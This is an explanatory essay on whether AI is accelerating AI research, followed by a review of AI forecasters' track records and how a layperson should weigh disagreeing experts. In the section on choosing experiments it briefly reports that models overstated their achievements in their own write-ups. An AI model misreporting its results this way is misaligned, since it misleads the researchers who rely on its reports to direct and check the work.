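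Something other than AI could have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of four measures of capability found that progress had already sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024, which came from a new training method and not a feedback loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the new acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred.

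Outsiders cannot check the reasons for that guess, because Anthropic redacted them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

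Mowshowitz thinks the redactions suggest that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. A better reason to trust the result is that it surprised METR's team, which, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

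Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In its August risk report, it said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa recounts that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

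### Whether a doubled pace feeds on itself

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Research improves only the methods. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, because the half that comes from computing power has not sped up.

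Discovering new methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To triple the rate with the same chips, a company needs nine times as much labour. The table applies the same calculation to other rates.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of new methods | Labour needed with the same chips |
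|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | About 3 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |

Cotra's own estimate is that doubling the pace would take four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. A team ten times as large would not achieve the same, since people in large teams get in each other's way.

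Anthropic's employees informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match deserves little weight, because the calculation is sensitive to how much labour matters relative to chips. Tripling the rate of discovery would take nearly 40 times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.3 instead of the square root's 0.5, and about five times if it were 0.7. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had saved them 20%.

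Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Sceptics can reply from the table that to go from twice the old pace to four times, Anthropic would need to multiply its labour by more than five again, unless it had many more chips for experiments. AI might provide the extra labour, since models are cheap to copy and each new one works faster or better. But for progress to keep accelerating, each step has to multiply labour by more than the last.

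METR's figure compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether this is happening. Progress that switched to a faster steady rate in October 2025 could produce the same figure as progress that has been accelerating ever since. Mowshowitz says the public models' scores are also compatible with a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation, but they do not show that the pace is still rising.

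A small experiment offers some support for compounding. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

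Random assignment avoids relying on people's own sense of their productivity. The study also compares newer models with older ones, which is the right comparison because compounding requires newer models to help researchers more than older ones did. But it was a pilot, and it measured a program's running time, which is about as easy to check as any result in AI research. Participants also did not have to decide what was worth working on.

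### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether AI can do that harder part of research, and they seem to contradict each other. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did all the programming, to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it needed about 43% as much to get equally far.

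This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, models overtook the best of the experts only three or four months before Opus 5.5 was tested. The result is important for the argument about bottlenecks because, if experiments limit the pace of research, a model that needs fewer of them directly eases the shortage of chips.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, self-distillation policy optimisation, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Two newer models already knew of the method, which spoiled the test for them, but even they did not fully match it.

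The results are compatible because the tasks and the human standards are different. In TasteVal, a model is given a question and chooses experiments that will answer it with few resources. In the Epoch study, it has to produce an idea it was not given. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with people who attempted the same tasks, whereas Owen and Bye compared it with a published success. Most researchers who try to invent a training method do not come up with one that good, so a score of 15% does not mean that a model is far worse than an ordinary researcher. Owen and Bye also had usable scores for only two models, and Opus 5.5 was not one of them.

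METR's doubling is consistent with both studies because Anthropic's models work with its researchers, who can supply the ideas while AI writes the code, chooses many of the experiments and runs them. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had been waiting for. Good interns can make a research group much faster, but someone still has to direct the group's work.

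This division of labour could limit the loop. As experiments get cheaper, progress will depend more on good ideas, and people's ability to supply them is not growing much. The models' poor judgement of their own work is another obstacle. In the Epoch study, their write-ups overstated their achievements. If an automated laboratory mistook its failures for discoveries, it would base its next experiments on them, and errors could compound instead of progress. However, the trend in TasteVal is steep, and nobody has shown that inventing methods is a separate skill that improves more slowly.

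Another year of data from Anthropic would do much to settle the matter. If the loop is compounding, the company's index should rise clearly faster between October 2026 and October 2027 than in the year before, and by more than the extra chips can explain. If it again rises at about twice the old rate, AI will have given research a large but steady boost. METR would need the same access as before, and a few months of data would not be enough, because its current estimate is too uncertain to distinguish twice the old rate from three times.

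### Learning something new

If Chollet and Sutton are right that current models lack a basic ability to learn, the models should do well on familiar kinds of work, do badly on truly new ones and gain little from practice. The other side expects longer memory, notes and frequent retraining to make up for most of this weakness.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to expose the weakness by using unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning and 62.7% without it, using the same model parameters. More than a third of the possible score therefore depended on whether Astra retained its earlier reasoning, a problem engineers could fix without a new theory of learning.

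MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, argues that the adapter is fair in itself, because products such as ChatGPT may keep a model's reasoning in ordinary use. It objects to OpenAI's chart, which compares the score Astra achieved with the adapter to the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The chart therefore exaggerates how much Astra improved on its predecessors. Even so, a language model can now master unfamiliar environments of this kind.

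The ARC Prize team described Astra's score as a real step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Chollet had reacted to o3 in much the same way, although he later shortened his forecast for AGI.

When o3 passed the first ARC benchmark, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Building a new benchmark after AI passes the last one is consistent with that standard, though some people regard it as moving the goalposts. The standard does make each test one-sided, because failing it counts against AGI while passing it only prompts a search for another weakness. The time AI takes to pass a benchmark after its release may be better evidence than any single score, and so far no later ARC benchmark has lasted as long as the first.

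Models still have trouble learning from examples in ordinary work. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new chart. The model's chart had too much information to communicate clearly, while an Epoch designer given the same assignment produced a clean, simple one. This task differs from an ARC puzzle, where the solver looks for an exact rule and can check it against the examples. A designer following a house style has no such rule and has to notice what the samples leave out. Some of the difficulty that sceptics attribute to learning may therefore be difficulty with judgement, which also appears elsewhere in Epoch's tests.

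The most direct evidence on whether models can learn from practice comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch had models play it ten times to see whether they improved. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to get substantially better over the ten games, and that they gained almost as much as people did. This result counts against the claim that models cannot learn from experience after release.

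Sutton could reply that ten games give a model very little time to learn. An accountant or a nurse keeps improving for years, and much of what they learn is about particular clients, patients and colleagues who aren't described in any training data. A model that relies on notes has to find the right note when it needs it, which gets harder as the notes accumulate. The game also has rules and a score, so a player can tell what went wrong more easily than an employee whose manager ignores a report without comment.

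A longer trial in a real workplace would test the claim properly. An employer could give a model and several new recruits the same unfamiliar job for six months. The model could keep unlimited notes, but its developer could not retrain it. Managers would then grade work from the first and last months without knowing who had done it. If the model improved as much as the recruits, most jobs would not require the kind of learning that Sutton says is missing. If it improved for a week and then stopped, his objection would still stand, no matter how well the model had scored on ARC-AGI-3.

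## Who has forecast AI progress well

Nobody has yet run the longer trials that could settle those questions, so an outsider might look instead at who has been right about AI before.

### Ninety-five old predictions

The best-known study of past AI forecasts is discouraging. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint when someone gave a range, and the dates were often fifty years apart. Forecasters most commonly predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the predictions labelled "expert", 34% put its arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the rest.

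They also tested the old joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala were wrong to conclude that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs' predictions, and that both looked like predictions that had already failed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording whether those people were experts. As a result, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. When Armstrong redid the count, predictions of 10 to 25 years were still common, but they made up 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI and only 27% of those by other AI researchers.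 Another 23% of the other researchers' predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains what is wrong with the comparison to failed predictions. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those six but only a third of all nine. Because short predictions fail first, the failed ones will be shorter on average than the full set, even if people's prediction habits never change. If the failed predictions resemble the full set, the later predictions must have been different from the earlier ones.

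The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is still a fair reason for suspicion, but a sensible forecast can stay the same as time passes. If AGI needs one discovery that is equally likely every year, and the median wait is twenty years, it will still be twenty years after a decade without the discovery. Someone who made this forecast in 1950, 1970 and 1990 had a one-in-eight chance of seeing all three dates pass without AGI, even if the forecast was reasonable.

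The cluster also comes from people who volunteered a date in public. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that such people give dates roughly a decade earlier than survey respondents. The old predictions are therefore a good reason to put wide margins around a twenty-year forecast today, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend, but they don't show that the true date is later than forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, is that most people who predict AGI get no feedback. People learn to judge well when they make the same kind of judgement often and soon find out whether they were right, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that forecasters could estimate how long hard work would take but not when somebody would have an insight. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will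 solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

They suggested that experts make interim predictions that somebody can check, and since 2022 several groups have done this on a large scale.

### The 2022 tournament

Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the organisers, participants worked in teams and had an incentive to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

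By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned what AI would be able to do:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
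| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all of them. The tournament is therefore closer to one test of beliefs about how fast language models would improve than to four. Treating the results as independent would make the evidence for the experts look overwhelming, since they would then have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

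Experts forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate, experts expected more from their own technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

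Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions do well when many questions concern unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat assuming that the trend would continue.

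The tournament also had a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and domain experts gave it 9%, but nobody can score either forecast yet. Only five domain experts answered, so a different five could easily have produced quite a different figure.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

The same institute's LEAP panel also underestimated AI, even though its members had seen much better models. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

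This jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the benchmark's hard set contained only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each but three between them, so AI as a whole had gained two problems. Still, GPT-5.2 reached within weeks a score that the experts had expected to take five years.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters expected a horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts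 did, so their reputation for underestimating AI may already be out of date.

People who follow AI closely did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
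| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
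| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were impressive, though some were easier because of when they were made. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Two thirds of the forecasters answered after that, when a forecast of 40% required assuming much less further progress.

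They were much less accurate about revenue. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure used an old number for OpenAI, but even tripling the correct total for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters with unusually short timelines underestimated how much people would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

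### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

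That allowance is generous, since something promised in six months that takes eighteen is wrong by a factor of three. Todd also chose a period in which progress sped up, which makes anyone who habitually predicts fast progress look like a good forecaster.

His account of his own errors is more useful than the ranking. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. An improvement from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

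Hardly anyone foresaw the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and it happened in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

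### Promises that did not come true

Over longer periods, and outside software, the optimists have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The successful prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, on which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano.

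Altman may have been wrong by only a few months, since Karpathy thought that coding agents had basically started working in December 2025. Musk was much further off, since AI still can't do every job that ordinary people can.

The oldest of the four forecasts is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and hospitals still had too few. Following Hinton's advice would have been a mistake, but headcount is weak evidence about his technical claim, because a hospital may need more radiologists even if software reads some scans better than they do. Hinton wrongly inferred whom hospitals would hire from what he expected AI to do, and the Ledger's grading wrongly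 uses hiring to judge his forecast of what AI could do.

Car and technology executives did even worse. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives were making in 2017. Eighteen of them were for 2025 or earlier, and none of those had come true. Todd's rule would not have corrected them all. Even tripling the wait would have moved a 2017 prediction for 2019 only to 2023, which was still too early.

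### Brooks's own record

Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. By his own assessment he was slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers had thought him too pessimistic. He had said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 9%. He had hoped someone would by now have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, but nobody has.

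Brooks also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. Language models fit this well, since the paper that introduced the transformer appeared in 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date.

Brooks's clearest error was his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years ahead of his date by his own count. Brooks doesn't accept it as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck and the cars are still limited in where they will stop. He calls such qualified verdicts "hemming and hawing". His caveats about the technology are right, but someone who had used his forecast to decide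 whether to become a taxi driver in San Francisco would have been badly misled.

Most of Brooks's predictions also have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them correct if the technology arrives late or never. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every invention would have a nearly perfect score today without telling readers anything. Brooks took more risk than that by naming dates only a few years away that often contradicted what companies were promising, but the format still favours him in any field where progress is slow. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he settled seven predictions early, including two about robots on which he had seen almost no progress in eight years.

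### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

The most admired forecast on the other side is a story, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which described in August 2021 how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. He predicted that companies would turn models that could predict text into chatbots, then let them write notes to themselves before answering, and later have several copies check one another's work. Companies did all of this, in roughly that order, and AI assistants that work on their own for long periods arrived about when he expected.

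*Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) extracts 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years. The grader judged 19 of them right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The share judged fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of the story builds on the one before. The grades are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

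Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about society. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which it hasn't done. He also thought companies would build new chip factories quickly enough to ease the shortage by 2024. He predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes.

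Readers remember Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because its predictions turned out well, but many people speculated about AI that year, and one of them was likely to come close. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. His later results suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, he came 41st of 413, and his colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Another colleague, Eli Lifland, kept his name off the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how to settle the questions. Kokotajlo, Vollmer and Larsen did worst on benchmarks where they had predicted too much progress.

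### How the questions decide the score

Brooks and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI will transform the world, but both have good forecasting records. This is possible because Brooks mostly made predictions about cars, robots and rockets, and Kokotajlo mostly about software. Where their subjects overlapped, they often agreed. For example, Kokotajlo's scenario also had no self-driving cars, and no extra economic growth from AI by 2026.

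The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an optimist gives every promised advance an 80% chance and a doubter gives each one 20%. A survey asks about eight benchmarks, all of which AI goes on to master, and two household robots, neither of which appears. The optimist scores 0.16 and the doubter 0.52. If the survey had asked about two benchmarks and eight robots instead, the same beliefs would have given the optimist 0.52 and the doubter 0.16.

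Real collections of forecasts are skewed in similar ways. The AI Forecast Ledger selects the predictions that drew the most attention, usually because they were extreme, so a high failure rate is unsurprising. LEAP and the AI Digest survey both ask about benchmarks, where forecasts are easy to check and AI has improved fastest.

A forecasting score is also hard to interpret if the forecasts came without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts for the year ahead. Getting 48% fully right is impressive only if most of the forecasts seemed unlikely when they were made.

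### Good forecasts of benchmarks and the date of AGI

Even fair, well-scored questions about the coming year may not show who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's review, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

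The forecasters in the AI Futures Project's review were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project says it would be naive to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for 2030. The forecasters who expected it later were about as accurate, so the same reasoning would support their dates. The review also provides little evidence about people with very long timelines, because 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040.

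Two people can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much can be inferred from a high score about real work. Settling that would take questions on which the two expect different answers, such as how many people will still have jobs, and not just another year of benchmark results. The 2022 tournament includes a question about the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, but nobody can score it until 2030.

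## How to weigh a minority of experts against a majority

Forecasting records don't settle who is right about AGI, so an outsider has to judge the experts in other ways. Jurors have the same problem when two expert witnesses contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) whether a layperson can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, ratings of the experts' competence by people qualified to judge it, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

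### What a layperson can judge

A layperson can't check most of the technical claims in an argument about AGI, but can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers all of them and the other answers none, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, because a well-coached witness has them too.

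In 2016 this test favoured the people who took AGI seriously, since Karnofsky had argued his case at length while Ng had made a joke. The test is less useful now that Erdil, Naam and Narayanan have published detailed arguments on the other side. People who forecast AGI for a living also have a reply ready to almost any objection, unlike a professor who thinks about the subject only when answering a survey. Their fluency is some reason to trust them, because it shows they have spent longer on the question, but people who work full-time on a false theory also become fluent in defending it.

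Credentials don't separate the sides either. Hinton and Bengio take near-term AGI seriously, while LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, denies that language models will lead to AGI. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because the authority granting it certifies that someone has mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. The Turing Award recognizes great contributions to computing rather than the ability to predict when AGI will arrive, for which no institution gives a prize.

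Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that what people offer as expert opinion often includes matters outside the expert's field, such as values. A computer scientist who says AGI is too distant for governments to worry about is making both a forecast about technology and a judgement about how long governments need to prepare, and knowledge of AI helps only with the forecast.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether one happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently knows something that others don't. The arrival of AGI is a single event that hasn't happened yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly.

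### When a larger group deserves more weight

Having more experts on one side does not always make that side more likely to be right. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For someone who already knows the guru's opinion, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence that it is true.

Followers who copy an expert only some of the time may also add no evidence by agreeing. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to predict AGI by 2035 if it will arrive by then as if it won't. Hearing the prediction should double a listener's odds. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently should double them again. But if the second expert accepts 80% of what the first says, whether or not it is true, his agreement should not change the odds any further. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second expert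 believing it. The second opinion adds support only if P(Y | X and H) is greater than P(Y | X and not-H).

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. Goldman says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists, because he assumes creationists depend more heavily on their leaders.

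Other philosophers think Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but thinks dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a follower may think critically before agreeing. Barnett illustrates this in *Belief Dependence* with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the student first checks the answer for mistakes, or checks that his classmate is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. Lackey accepts that his agreement is worthless if he copies blindly, but she blames his irrationality rather than his dependence.

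Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. One person can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of others can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When the methods disagree, the millions deserve no more trust than the one, because they all used the same method. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known. This also explains why the careful copier's opinion adds something, since he might have found a mistake and refused to copy.

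A thousand people who extend the trend in METR's time horizons have all used the same method, even if they have never met. The same is true of a thousand sceptics who reason that confident predictions of AGI have always failed. By Barnett's test, the reversals by Bengio and Hinton in 2023 carry more weight than another prediction of AGI from the head of an AI company, because nobody could have predicted the reversals from what the two men had said for decades. They still count as fewer than two independent opinions, since both men were reacting to the same few models in the same few months.

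Summaries of expert opinion can also lead to double counting. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts some weight on each of five groups of forecasters and concludes that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. The summary is sensible, but a writer who cites it as a sixth source alongside the five groups counts their forecasts twice.

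### How much information a thousand forecasters carry

Statisticians can calculate how much accuracy a group of forecasters loses when their errors are correlated. Suppose all forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts is then as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 forecasters and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000/100.9, or about ten independent forecasts.

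| Forecasters | Independent equivalent, correlation 0.1 | Independent equivalent, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, one forecaster's error accounts for only 1% of the variation in another's. But even with a correlation this slight, a group of any size carries no more information than ten independent forecasters. In general, the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors. A group of ten whose errors correlate at 0.1 carries more information than a group of 1,000 whose errors correlate at 0.3.

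Nobody can measure these correlations for AGI forecasts until AGI arrives and the errors become known. But the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey went to the same conferences, read many of the same papers and had just seen the same chatbots, so their answers amount to far fewer than 2,778 independent pieces of evidence. A large sample therefore measures researchers' opinions much more precisely than it predicts when AGI will arrive.

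Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues regard these as independent methods whose agreement strengthens the evidence. The agreement does help, but the same language models influenced all three. If language models make AGI look closer than it is, all three methods are likely to give dates that are too early.

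### Whether experts should move towards each other

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Each knows that the other is intelligent and well informed. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change either man's mind.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. By a peer, he means someone they would have expected to be right as often as they are when the two disagree. He imagines two friends who watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right in each disagreement, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude that she is much the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that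 she should have been only 50% confident each time.

David Christensen's example of a restaurant bill seems to show that giving both sides equal weight can't always be right. Two friends work out their shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 surely needn't think the two answers equally likely. Elga agrees, because that friend would have said before doing the sum that an answer that looked insane to her was probably wrong. But if each friend finds the other's answer insane, and each was right about equally often in earlier disputes of this kind, the two answers deserve equal weight.

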